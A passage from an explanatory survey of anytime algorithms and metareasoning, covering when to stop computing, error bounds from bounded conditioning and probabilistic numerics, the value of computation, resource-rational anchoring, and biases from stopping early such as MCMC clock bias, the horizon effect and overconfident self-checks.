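An average also hides how much the results vary. An average score of 0.9 could mean that every answer scores 0.9, or that nine in ten are perfect and the tenth is worthless. The difference matters to someone who will use only one answer, so Zilberstein also uses profiles that record the probability distribution of quality at each moment. These show how often bad results occur, but not whether the current problem will produce one.

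An anytime algorithm's performance curve can change completely on a new type of problem. Lemons and colleagues found that triangle search usually beat earlier anytime algorithms on sliding-tile puzzles and beat them throughout on block-restacking problems. But on puzzles that involve sorting a stack of 50 pancakes by flipping part of it, at least one rival had solved every problem before triangle search, on its standard setting, had solved any. The pancake puzzles have long solutions and a very accurate guide to which moves are promising. A rival can follow this guide almost straight to a solution, while triangle search spends more and more time on alternatives as it goes deeper. This result would have been hard to predict from a profile measured on the other puzzles.

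*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, therefore recommends testing on whole problems that the designers did not use during development, not just on new examples of familiar ones. This gives a more realistic estimate, but no set of tests can include every type of problem. A conditional profile has the same limitation because it can adjust only for features the designer thought to measure.

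### An interval that narrows

Another approach is to calculate limits on the error for the particular problem. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) does this for *belief networks*, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of propositions depend on one another. Calculating a probability can take a very long time if the diagram contains loops. But if you assume particular values for a few well-chosen propositions, the loops no longer matter and the calculation is quick. You do this for every combination of values those propositions can take, then average the results, weighting each case by its probability given the evidence.

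*Bounded conditioning* processes the cases from heaviest to lightest. A case it hasn't processed could contribute anything from nothing to its full weight, so the lower limit on the answer assumes a probability of 0 in all the remaining cases, and the upper limit assumes 1.

Suppose a doctor wants the probability that a patient has a condition, and there are four cases with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of the condition turns out to be 0.9 in the first case, 0.6 in the second, 0.2 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth.

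| Cases processed | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

The width is always the total weight of the remaining cases. If treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.6, the doctor can start it after considering two cases, because the other two could not change the decision. If the threshold is 0.7, the doctor has to consider all four.

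The interval narrows faster when the weights are more unequal. Horvitz and colleagues consider a network with 15 two-valued propositions to fix, which gives 32,768 cases. If all the cases have equal weight, processing 6% of them removes only 6% of the width. If each proposition independently has a 75% chance of being true, the heaviest 6% of cases carry about 69% of the weight. They also tested a real intensive-care network that broke down into 108 cases. Each case took about five seconds, so a full answer took nine minutes, but most of the narrowing came early.

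If new evidence arrives before the program has processed every case, the program no longer has the exact weights and must put limits on those too. The interval covers only the answer that the full calculation would give, so the patient's real chances may lie outside it if the network misrepresents the disease.

The interval also does not provide a single best estimate. After one case in the example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.95. Someone who has to bet at that point needs a single credence, and choosing one requires an assumption about the remaining cases.

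### Treating a calculation as something to estimate

Methods in probabilistic numerics make such assumptions explicit. They treat the result of a calculation as unknown and give a probability distribution for it, which narrows as the calculation proceeds. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the field to work by Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s.

*Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) uses the area under the curve exp(−sin²(3*x*) − *x*²) as an example. A computer can find the curve's height at any point almost instantly, but there is no simple formula for the area. The traditional trapezoid rule estimates the area by calculating the height at several points, joining those points on the curve with straight lines, and adding up the area underneath.

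The probabilistic version starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the curves that might pass through those points. Each measurement rules out some of them, and the curves that remain imply a distribution for the area. With one prior, under which curves tend to be fairly jagged, the average of this distribution is exactly the trapezoid estimate, so the method adds an error bar to the same answer.

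The error bar is reliable only if the prior suits the curve. The curve in the example is much smoother than a typical curve under the jagged prior, so the real error shrinks faster than the error bar, which ends up too wide. A prior for very smooth curves gives a faster and better-calibrated estimate for this curve. But when Hennig and colleagues switched to a jagged curve, the smooth prior gave an error bar that was far too narrow. A program can use the measurements to choose between priors, though this takes extra computing.

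Ordinary numerical programs also estimate their errors, mainly to decide when to stop. Hennig and colleagues argue that a full distribution is more useful because the next program in a chain can use it to allow for the uncertainty in its input.

### Adding unfinished computation to limited data

This idea has particularly influenced work on *Gaussian processes*, a method for estimating an unknown function from data. At each point, the method gives a best estimate and a variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. With *n* data points, the exact calculation takes time proportional to *n*³, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. People usually stop early or take shortcuts, then use the result as if it were exact.

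Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead add the uncertainty caused by the unfinished calculation to the uncertainty caused by limited data. For example, suppose a single unknown quantity has a variance of 1 before any measurements, and you have four measurements of it whose errors also have a variance of 1. After you process *k* of them, its variance is 1/(*k* + 1).

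| Measurements processed | Variance due to limited data | Variance due to unfinished computation | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Reducing the 0.20 would take more measurements, not more computation. The rest of the variance comes from stopping early. In a large problem, calculating the two parts separately would take too long, but calculating the combined variance takes much less computation, so the method can report it without the result of the full calculation.

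The order of work matters here too. A step can use a weighted mix of measurements instead of one. In this example, a single step that uses the sum of all four would remove the computational uncertainty, because the sum contains all the information the measurements provide about the quantity.

Wenger and colleagues prove that the combined uncertainty also gives a worst-case limit on the error, relative to a measure of the true function's size and roughness. The limit holds only if that function belongs to the class the model assumes. On datasets of about 5,000 to 57,000 training examples, their method predicted better than a popular shortcut that ignores computational uncertainty, but it was slower, taking time proportional to *n*² for each step. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a version whose computing time grows only in proportion to *n*, and *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature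 for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the approach to other calculations with large tables of numbers.

An error bar that allows for unfinished work can still be badly calibrated. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) found that the most common version of the method often gives error bars that are far too wide for how close its estimates are to the truth. This version gets good estimates quickly by using the data to choose each step, but it calculates uncertainty as if the steps didn't depend on the data, which leaves out some of the information gained. The paper proves that the error bars are calibrated, on average over the problems the model assumes, if the underlying equation-solver is calibrated and meets some mild conditions. It also presents a version that uses such a solver, which works best when it runs for only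 a few steps and makes predictions at only a few points.

*Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024) uses the combined uncertainty to estimate the range of conditions from which a robot can safely return to a stable state. If the error bars are too wide, the robot may avoid conditions it could handle. Calculating the error bars also takes computing time, which is scarce on the small processors that make early stopping necessary.

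## Deciding whether to think longer or act now

A performance profile shows how much an algorithm's answers tend to improve with time, but not whether a better answer is worth the wait. One approach to that decision is to treat thinking as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. I. J. Good suggested this for chess programs in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), and it became a general method in the 1980s. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) measured the worth of a search step on the same scale as the worth of a move. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied the same idea to emergency medicine.

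### The value of computation

The *value of computation* is the expected gain in the quality of the eventual action from computing further, minus the cost of doing so:

value of computation = E[max *U*₁(*a*)] − max *U*₀(*a*) − cost.

Here *U*₀(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* given the reasoner's present credences, and *U*₁(*a*) is its expected utility given the credences the reasoner will have after computing. E is the average over the computation's possible results. The reasoner should continue while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

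Suppose the reasoner can either use 2,491 as a prime, which gains 1 if it is prime and loses 5 if it isn't, or decline, which is worth 0. Each division reduces the payoff by *c*. After fourteen divisions, its credence that the number is prime is 10/11, so using the number is worth 10/11 − 5/11 = 5/11. If it does the last division first, it will use the number only if it is prime, which is worth 10/11 − *c*. The last division therefore adds 5/11 − *c*, where the 5/11 comes entirely from preventing a loss of 5 in the one case in eleven where the number isn't prime. The reasoner should do the last division if *c* is below 5/11, or about 0.45.

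Leaving aside the time and resources it uses, a computation never has negative value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves this by noting that the reasoner could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the reasoner interprets the result correctly.

A computation can be informative without being valuable. If wrongly using the number lost only 0.1, the last division would still settle the question, but it would be worth 1/11 × 0.1, or about 0.009, before subtracting any penalty for the computation. Tuisov shows that a reasoner that always picks the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value available.

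When thinking improves an answer smoothly, the reasoner should stop once another moment of thought would add no more value than the delay removes. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, give an example in which the answer is worth 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) after *t* seconds. If each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from that value, the reasoner should stop after 9.16 seconds. If each second subtracts 0.08, the reasoner should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value of thinking falls from 0.23 to 0.02.

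### The trouble with looking one step ahead

To value a computation exactly, you have to consider everything the reasoner might do afterwards, including further computations. Russell and Wefald simplified this by valuing each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search method at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

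The 2,491 problem shows how the assumption fails. After eleven divisions, 13 integers remain and ten of them are prime. Using the number is worth 10/13 − 15/13 = −5/13, so the reasoner would decline. If it divides by 37 and finds no factor, its credence that the number is prime rises to 10/12, which makes using the number exactly as good as declining. The division therefore gains nothing, even before subtracting the penalty *c* for doing it, and a reasoner that looks one step ahead gives up. But completing all four remaining divisions is worth at least 10/13 − 4*c*, and slightly more on average because the reasoner can stop as soon as it finds a factor.

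In the table, *c* is 0.05 and the reasoner takes the divisors in order. The last two columns show the reasoner's net gain compared with acting at once.

| Divisions done | Best action now | Gain from one more division, then acting | Gain from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Decline (0) | −0.05 | 0.59 |
| 12 | Either (0) | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 13 | Use it (0.45) | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| 14 | Use it (0.45) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

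The one-step rule fails in a different way after thirteen divisions. Dividing by 43 would eliminate nothing, so the rule favours using the number immediately, at a credence of 91%. For 2,491, this loses 5, although two more divisions would have revealed the factor.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best possible plan would stop. But it often stops too early, because it can take several computations to change a reasoner's mind about what to do. They also prove that the expected number of computations under the best plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. After eleven divisions this limit is (10/13)/0.05, or about 15, while the true expected number is 3.6.

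That limit applies to the average. In a single case, a reasoner may rationally deliberate for longer than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues imagine a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The reasoner can simulate the second option, and each simulation subtracts a small fixed amount from its payoff. Its estimate of that option depends only on the difference between simulated successes and failures, so whenever the two are equal, the reasoner is back where it started. If the first simulation was worthwhile, another is worthwhile at every tie. The counts are unlikely to keep returning to a tie for long, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough.

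The same logic applies to divisions the reasoner has already done. At the start, finishing the 2,491 problem takes 3.8 divisions on average, since most integers have a small factor. With a penalty of 0.05 per division, the expected penalty is 0.19 and the expected gain is only 0.10, so the reasoner should decline without dividing. But if it has already done eleven divisions, it should finish, because stopping won't undo those penalties.

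### Monitoring progress

Looking further ahead corrects these errors, but the number of possible futures grows quickly. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, do most of the calculation before the algorithm starts. They use many trial runs to estimate how likely an answer at one level of quality is to reach each other level after a further interval. A computer then works backwards from the latest possible stopping time, comparing the value of stopping at each point with the value of continuing and choosing well from then on. (The last column of the table above comes from the same calculation.) This method, called *dynamic programming*, produces an instruction to stop or continue for each combination of time and quality. While the algorithm runs, a monitor only has to look up the instruction for the current combination. Since checking on progress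 can take time, Hansen and Zilberstein also calculate how often to check.

They prove that the one-step rule is good enough if the expected gain from another step never rises as quality improves, and each extra moment of delay reduces utility by at least as much as the last. Trial division breaks the first condition, because dividing by 43 achieves nothing and then dividing by 47 finds a factor. The bounded conditioning method from the previous section can break it too, when the expected improvement is flat for a while and then substantial.

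A monitor also has to judge the quality of the current answer. A program looking for a short tour of several cities might find one of length 250, which is perfect if no shorter tour exists but poor if the shortest is 100. The shortest length is usually unknown, so the monitor has to estimate quality, for example by comparing the tour's length with a lower bound on the length of any tour.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, use a monitor that records the quality of the algorithm's answers on the current problem and fits a curve to predict the quality of later ones. This removes the need for the trial runs, which often number more than a thousand. One version stops when it predicts no net gain from the next step, and the other stops when it predicts no net gain at any later time.

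They tested both on touring problems of five sizes and measured how much utility each lost compared with the best possible stopping time.

| Method of prediction | Loss when looking one step ahead | Loss when looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted during the run | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |
| Profile from earlier runs | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |

Looking further ahead mattered much more than the prediction method. The fitted curve beat a method that Hansen and Zilberstein had proved optimal. This was possible because their proof assumes an exact profile, and in practice the profile may not fit the current problem or machine. Svegliato and colleagues also tried their method on a robot that plans a path around obstacles. The robot took a risky path between some boxes when the penalty for time was high and went around them when it was low.

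A fitted curve works well when an algorithm improves in a regular way, as these did. It would be little use for 2,491, where nothing in the first fourteen credences suggests that the fifteenth will be 0. (Designers also learn stopping thresholds for language models, which a later section describes.)

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a division also takes thought, and it would be silly to spend a minute working out whether a one-second division is worthwhile. The reasoner could first consider whether that calculation is worth doing, but that takes thought too, and so on without end. People do stop somewhere. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

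One practical answer is to make the top level of reasoning so quick that nobody needs to deliberate about it. In Horvitz and Breese's example, a simple formula gives the stopping time. Applying it takes 0.01 seconds, which they include in the total, compared with 9.16 seconds of thinking about the problem itself. The reasoner still has to trust that the formula suits its problem. A more precise calculation can easily take more time than it saves. Tuisov notes that allocating computation optimally is generally as hard as solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that, for a reasoner that is already good, perfect reasoning about reasoning will often lead to the same solution as none at all, but with more computation. A modest amount of reasoning about reasoning can be better than either.

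Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, shift the problem of when to stop thinking from the agent to its designer. They call an agent *bounded optimal* if its program performs as well as any program could on its hardware and in its environment. Such an agent runs its program without having to justify each decision to stop, and the program may use a crude stopping rule if a better one would take too long. Similarly, *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats stopping as one of the choices in a policy that a program can learn in advance.

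The designer also has to decide how long to look for a good program, so the regress remains. But the designer does this work once and the agent benefits from it in many decisions, which justifies much more effort than a single choice would. A program designed for one environment may still stop at the wrong time in another.

The economist Barton Lipman gives a more theoretical answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). He considers someone who can take $100 or a mystery prize, which is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. They could also try to work out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of algorithms to help them choose a method. Each added option brings new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it. Lipman proves that if you keep enlarging the list of options, past infinity if necessary, you eventually reach a list that already includes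 every way of resolving uncertainty about the options on it. The person can then choose whichever option seems best to them.

This sequence is a tool for economists, and Lipman doesn't suggest that anyone should think through it. It shows that economists can consistently describe a person as choosing the best way to decide even though that person's reasoning is limited. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that these ever larger problems are increasingly unlike the ones people face. The effort needed to solve them rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits soon shrink.

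Thorstad also objects to inferring that an action is rational because a rational way of thinking produced it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Leaving quick answers unchecked may be a sensible policy, since checking everything would take too much time and effort, though it will sometimes let errors through. 10 cents is still a bad answer. If we judge the policy and the answer separately, we can say that someone stopped thinking at a reasonable point without calling their answer reasonable.

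### When the stop comes from outside

A known deadline changes the value of thinking even before it arrives, because a step may be useful only if there is time for another. Suppose a reasoner has done eleven divisions. If it has time for only one more, it should immediately decline to use the number, because no result of that division would make using it the better choice. If it has time for two, they are worth doing, with an expected gain of 0.29 and a penalty of 0.05 for each division.

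Once time has run out, a reasoner can only choose an action. Horvitz and colleagues consider a reasoner that hasn't finished calculating a probability and thinks the full calculation could give any of several figures. If it must act now, it should use the average of these figures, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

After one case, the doctor in the previous section's medical example knew only that the final probability would lie between 0.45 and 0.95. Horvitz and colleagues suggest treating every value between such limits as equally likely if nothing more is known. The average is then 0.70, which the doctor can compare with the threshold for treatment. The full calculation would have given 0.68.

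The spread of possible final probabilities affects the value of thinking longer, but not what to do when time runs out. Suppose one doctor is sure that the final probability will be 50%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 100%. If they have to act at once and can't revise the decision later, both should do the same thing. But if they get more time, only the second can gain by using it.

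### Stakes and defaults

Pollock uses two cases to show why a reasoner with evenly balanced evidence shouldn't pick a belief at random. In the first, you have equally good reasons for holding a picnic at either of two sites. You might as well choose at random, because either site is better than no picnic. In the second, a doctor has equally good evidence for each of two diseases. Neither is serious if left untreated, but the treatment for one would make the other much worse. Choosing at random could be disastrous, so the doctor should treat neither.

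Suppose the right treatment is worth 10, the wrong one −50 and no treatment 0. Choosing a treatment at random is worth −20 on average. Treatment is worthwhile only when the doctor's credence in one of the diseases is above 50/60, or 83%, whereas 50% is enough for the picnic.

Pollock concludes that what to believe and what to do are separate questions. In both cases the reasoner should admit that it doesn't know, then compare its possible actions given that ignorance. A reasoner that picked a belief at random and acted on it couldn't tell the two cases apart. Refusing to choose can also be a mistake, as in the medieval tale of the donkey that starved between two equally good bales of hay.

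Doing nothing is safe for Pollock's patient, but it isn't always safe. Horvitz and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and doctors don't treat her immediately, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, putting her on a ventilator could do serious harm. Patients with severe lung disease can take a long time to come off a ventilator, and a long hospital stay puts them at risk of dying from an illness such as pneumonia.

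The doctor should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold that depends on the harm of needless ventilation and the harm that ventilation would prevent if the patient is in failure. If these are 20 and 80 units, the threshold is 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. But ventilation prevents less harm the longer the patient has been in failure. If a delay reduces the harm prevented to 30 units, the threshold rises to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. A doctor who puts the probability of failure at 30% throughout should therefore ventilate at first but not after the delay. If the doctor waits for a more certain answer, it may come too late to help the patient.

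When Horvitz and colleagues ran such calculations on a model of intensive-care medicine, the program could often choose a treatment well before it finished calculating the probability.

### Partial and reversible action

A reasoner may have better options than acting fully or doing nothing. Suppose it can use 2,491 on a trial basis and withdraw it if a factor turns up. The trial gains only 0.5 if the number is prime, but loses only 1 if it isn't.

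| Divisions done | Credence | Full use | Trial use | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | −1.25 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 11 | 77% | −0.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 14 | 91% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 |

Each option is best at one of these stages: declining when credence is below 67%, the trial when it is between 67% and 89%, and full use when it is higher. A reasoner stopped after eleven divisions therefore gains from having the trial available. One stopped after fourteen would do better to choose full use, because the trial would give up half the prize to guard against a mistake that is now unlikely.

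Making an action smaller doesn't make it reversible. After eleven divisions, using the number for half the gain and half the loss would make the expected value half as negative, but still negative. The trial is worthwhile because it reduces the possible loss much more than the possible gain.

Hedging between two options can also fail. If Pollock's doctor gave half of each treatment and the effects were proportional to the dose, the patient would be certain to end up at −20. That is the same as the average result of choosing at random, and worse than leaving both diseases untreated. Giving half of each would be better than choosing at random only if the worst outcome were so bad that avoiding it justified giving up any chance of a good one.

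A reversible action has a further advantage if the reasoner can keep thinking after it acts. The standard formula for the value of computation doesn't include this. Tuisov's model, for instance, covers only thinking that comes before a single final decision. When thinking and acting alternate, the spread of possible answers also matters to the choice of action. If a reasoner expects to learn something decisive tomorrow, it has good reason to choose an action today that it can still change then, such as buying a refundable ticket.

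But refundable tickets usually cost more, and some decisions have no reversible option. The doctor with the breathless patient may find it hard to take her off a ventilator, and nobody can undo the harm of a cardiac arrest. If the doctor has to decide now, the only option is to weigh the two harms using the current credence.

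## How stopping early distorts the answer

A reasoner that acts on an unfinished answer can allow for it being rough, but may not notice that it is wrong in a predictable direction. Stopping early can cause such errors when the reasoner is still close to its starting point, stops because of a time limit, examines possibilities in a fixed order, or stops because its current answer looks good.

### Staying close to the starting point

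Some probability distributions are too complicated to calculate with directly, so programs sample from them instead. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible values, where each step depends only on the current value. Its rules ensure that, in the long run, the walk visits each value in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a quantity can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and each value is twice as probable as the one below it. The true average is 4.16. At each step, the sampler tosses a coin to propose a move up or down by one. It always accepts a move up, but accepts a move down only half the time, because the lower value is half as probable. If the move would take it outside the range, it stays where it is. The table gives the sampler's exact average position from two starting points.

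| Steps taken | Average when starting at 1 | Average when starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 4.63 |
| 5 | 2.81 | 4.41 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| No limit | 4.16 | 4.16 |

A sampler that stops early gives an answer that is, on average, too close to its starting value. Programmers therefore usually discard the early values, called the *burn-in*, and may run the sampler for thousands of steps.

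Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, argue that continuing until the bias is gone is often a poor use of time for someone who has to decide quickly. The distance from the right average shrinks roughly geometrically, so the first steps help most. Starting from 1 in the example, the first five steps raise the average by 1.81, the next five by 0.84, and all later steps together by 0.51. In their simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of penalties for delay, and stopping that early leaves a noticeable bias.

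### Does human anchoring work this way?

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman proposed that stopping early explains *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People then gave higher estimates of the share when the number was high. In their sampling account, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman suggest that people start from the anchor, make a few adjustments and stop, because removing the remaining bias would take more time than it is worth.

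Their model closely matched (with a correlation of 0.95) how far people had moved from their starting points in an earlier experiment, which asked questions such as how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. This is modest evidence, since there were only six questions and the model assumed that people's beliefs were centred on the true answers. A later version, in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), assumes people set the number of adjustments in advance and can adjust in either direction.

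Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust less when time is penalized and more when errors are penalized. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten previous departure times and the moment a commuter reached the stop, then clicked on a timeline to predict when the commuter would leave. They could earn up to 100 points per prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points per second, in some they lost 10 points per unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied.

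The first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, gave participants no anchor. The researchers inferred from the pattern of answers that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved 41% of the way to the true value. In the second, 43 people first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. They predicted an average delay of 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 minutes after an early one.

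| Penalties | Distance covered, no anchor supplied | Distance covered, anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 30% |
| Errors only | 58% | 44% |
| Time only | 20% | 25% |
| Both | 43% | 32% |

The percentages alone don't show that people stopped too early. Chance partly determined each departure, so even the best possible predictions would have covered less than the full distance on average. The differences between the rows are better evidence, and they go in the predicted direction. But careless clicking when accuracy earned people nothing could have produced much the same differences without any sampling.

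Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, doubt that the bus task measures anchoring, because it is so unlike the usual tasks. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no effect of time limits on anchoring. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either half or twice the true length. High hints raised estimates by 1,629 km compared with low hints when people had two minutes for the whole task, and by 1,507 km when they had no limit. That 122 km difference could easily be due to chance. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02. In two of the studies, which used unusual ways of answering, the ordinary anchoring effect didn't appear either.

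These results count most against the older idea that people adjust steadily in one direction until time runs out. They are less of a problem for Lieder and colleagues' model, which allows steps in both directions. If people plan only a few quick steps, even the seven seconds allowed in one study might be enough to finish them. Röseler and colleagues also didn't reward accuracy, so they didn't test the effect of penalizing errors.

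*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested large rewards with 1,236 students in Nairobi, whose reasoning tasks included making estimates after seeing a random number. Some students could earn a bonus worth more than a month's income, 100 times the standard payment. Those students spent about 40% longer on the tasks, but their estimates were not significantly more accurate. If anchoring came mainly from stopping too soon, the extra thought should have reduced it. Incentives seem to affect how far people adjust in the bus task, but the evidence that early stopping explains anchoring in general is weak.

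### Stopping by the clock

A sampler that has run long enough for its starting point not to matter can still give a biased answer if you stop it at a fixed time. Suppose it visits states A and B equally often, but takes one second to compute its next move from A and three seconds from B. It then spends three times as long in B as in A, so you will find it in B about 75% of the time, although B's true probability is 50%.

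Murray, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Anytime Monte Carlo*, prove the general rule. If π(*x*) is the true probability of state *x*, then the probability of finding the sampler in *x* at a distant fixed time is

α(*x*) = π(*x*) × (average time spent on a visit to *x*) / (average time spent on a visit to any state).

For B this gives 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75. Running the sampler longer doesn't help, because it still spends three-quarters of its time in B. The bias shrinks if you average over all the states visited so far, but some methods use only the final state.

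The time a step takes can depend on the state in ways that are easy to overlook. A statistical model with more components takes longer to evaluate. Even a few lines of code that record each accepted move can make some states last longer than others. Murray and colleagues recommend assuming some dependence and checking whether it matters.

Letting the sampler finish its current step does not always remove the bias. If the sampler in the example stays in the same state nine times out of ten, it will still be in B 70% of the time after the extra step. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would remove the bias, but it can waste time when many processors work together, because they all have to wait for the slowest.

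Murray and colleagues instead run one more sampler than they need on each processor. The samplers take turns, and when time runs out, the program discards the one whose turn it is. How long each remaining sampler has been waiting depends on the other samplers' calculations, not on its own state. With two samplers in the example, the active one is in B 75% of the time and the waiting one 50% of the time, so the program reports the waiting one's state. Murray and colleagues used this method on a cluster of 128 graphics processors, where a shared deadline reduced idle time. *Anytime Parallel Tempering* (2020) extends the correction to samplers that exchange states as they run.

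### What lies just beyond the search

A chess program can't examine every continuation, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. This procedure is called *minimax*. Its scores can be badly wrong if something important happens just after the last move it considers.

Suppose a chess program counts a pawn as 1 point and a queen as 9. If it searches only one move ahead and its queen can take a pawn, it scores the move at +1. If the opponent can then take the queen, the real result is −8.

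The program may also choose moves that only delay a loss until after its search ends. Suppose it searches four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the fourth. It could first offer a pawn that the opponent has to take. This uses up two moves, so the bishop is now lost on the sixth, beyond the search, and the program scores the plan at −1 instead of −3. It therefore gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −4. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s.

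The usual remedy is to extend the search where a position is unsettled. In *quiescence search*, the program keeps following captures past its normal limit until the position is quiet. This reveals the loss of the queen in the first example but may miss the loss of the bishop, because the program has an ordinary move to make before the capture. Another type of extension doesn't count forced exchanges toward the limit, so offering the pawn no longer hides the loss. But extensions take time, so the program can't look as far ahead elsewhere.

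Trial division has a similar bias. It tries small factors first, so the composite numbers that still look prime late in the process are always those with no small factors, such as 2,491.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Searching deeper to reduce the horizon effect almost always improves play in chess in practice. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many games in which searching deeper makes a program's choices more and more random, unless it can search to the end of the game.

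In the simplest of these games, every position offers two moves. Whenever the choice matters, one move leads to a won position and the other to a lost one. Suppose a program labels each position as won or lost, with an independent 10% chance of error on each. It chooses the move with the better label after minimax, or picks at random if the labels are equal. Nau's model gives the following results.

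| Moves searched | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

A program that looks one move ahead compares two labels, while one that looks ten moves ahead combines 1,024, and a single wrong label can change the best or worst result in its part of the tree. As these errors build up, the two moves more often receive the same final score, and the program has to guess between them. This happens 18% of the time with a one-move search and 64% of the time with a ten-move search.

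Nau thought that most games have this tendency to some degree, but that other factors usually outweigh it. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined which factors matter, including how many moves each position offers and how similar the values of neighbouring positions are. In chess, a winning position usually leads to other good positions, whereas in Nau's games the values change abruptly. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that the effect disappears in a model that represents the program's errors with finely graded scores. Nau's result shows that an interim answer can get worse with more computation even when every step is carried out correctly, but it is no reason to distrust deep search in chess.

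### Stopping because the answer looks good

In the older theory of anchoring that Röseler and colleagues tested, people adjust their estimate until it seems plausible. Suppose someone thinks that Mars could plausibly take between 600 and 770 days to orbit the sun. If they start from the Earth's 365 days and add 50 at a time, they will stop at 615, the first plausible value they reach, though the middle of their range is 685. If they start from 1,000 and subtract 50 at a time, they will stop at 750. In both cases they stop near the edge of the range closest to where they began.

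Stopping when confidence is high can also make a reasoner look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of a reasoner's draft answers are right. When it rereads a draft, it feels sure 90% of the time if the answer is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong, independently each time. If you choose one reading in advance, 90% of the answers it feels sure about on that reading will be right, so it is well calibrated when it reports 90% confidence.

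Now suppose it keeps rereading until it feels sure, then stops and reports the same 90%. A right answer will almost always pass within a few readings, but a wrong answer also gets several chances to pass.

| Readings allowed | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 41% | 71% |
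| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% | 61% |

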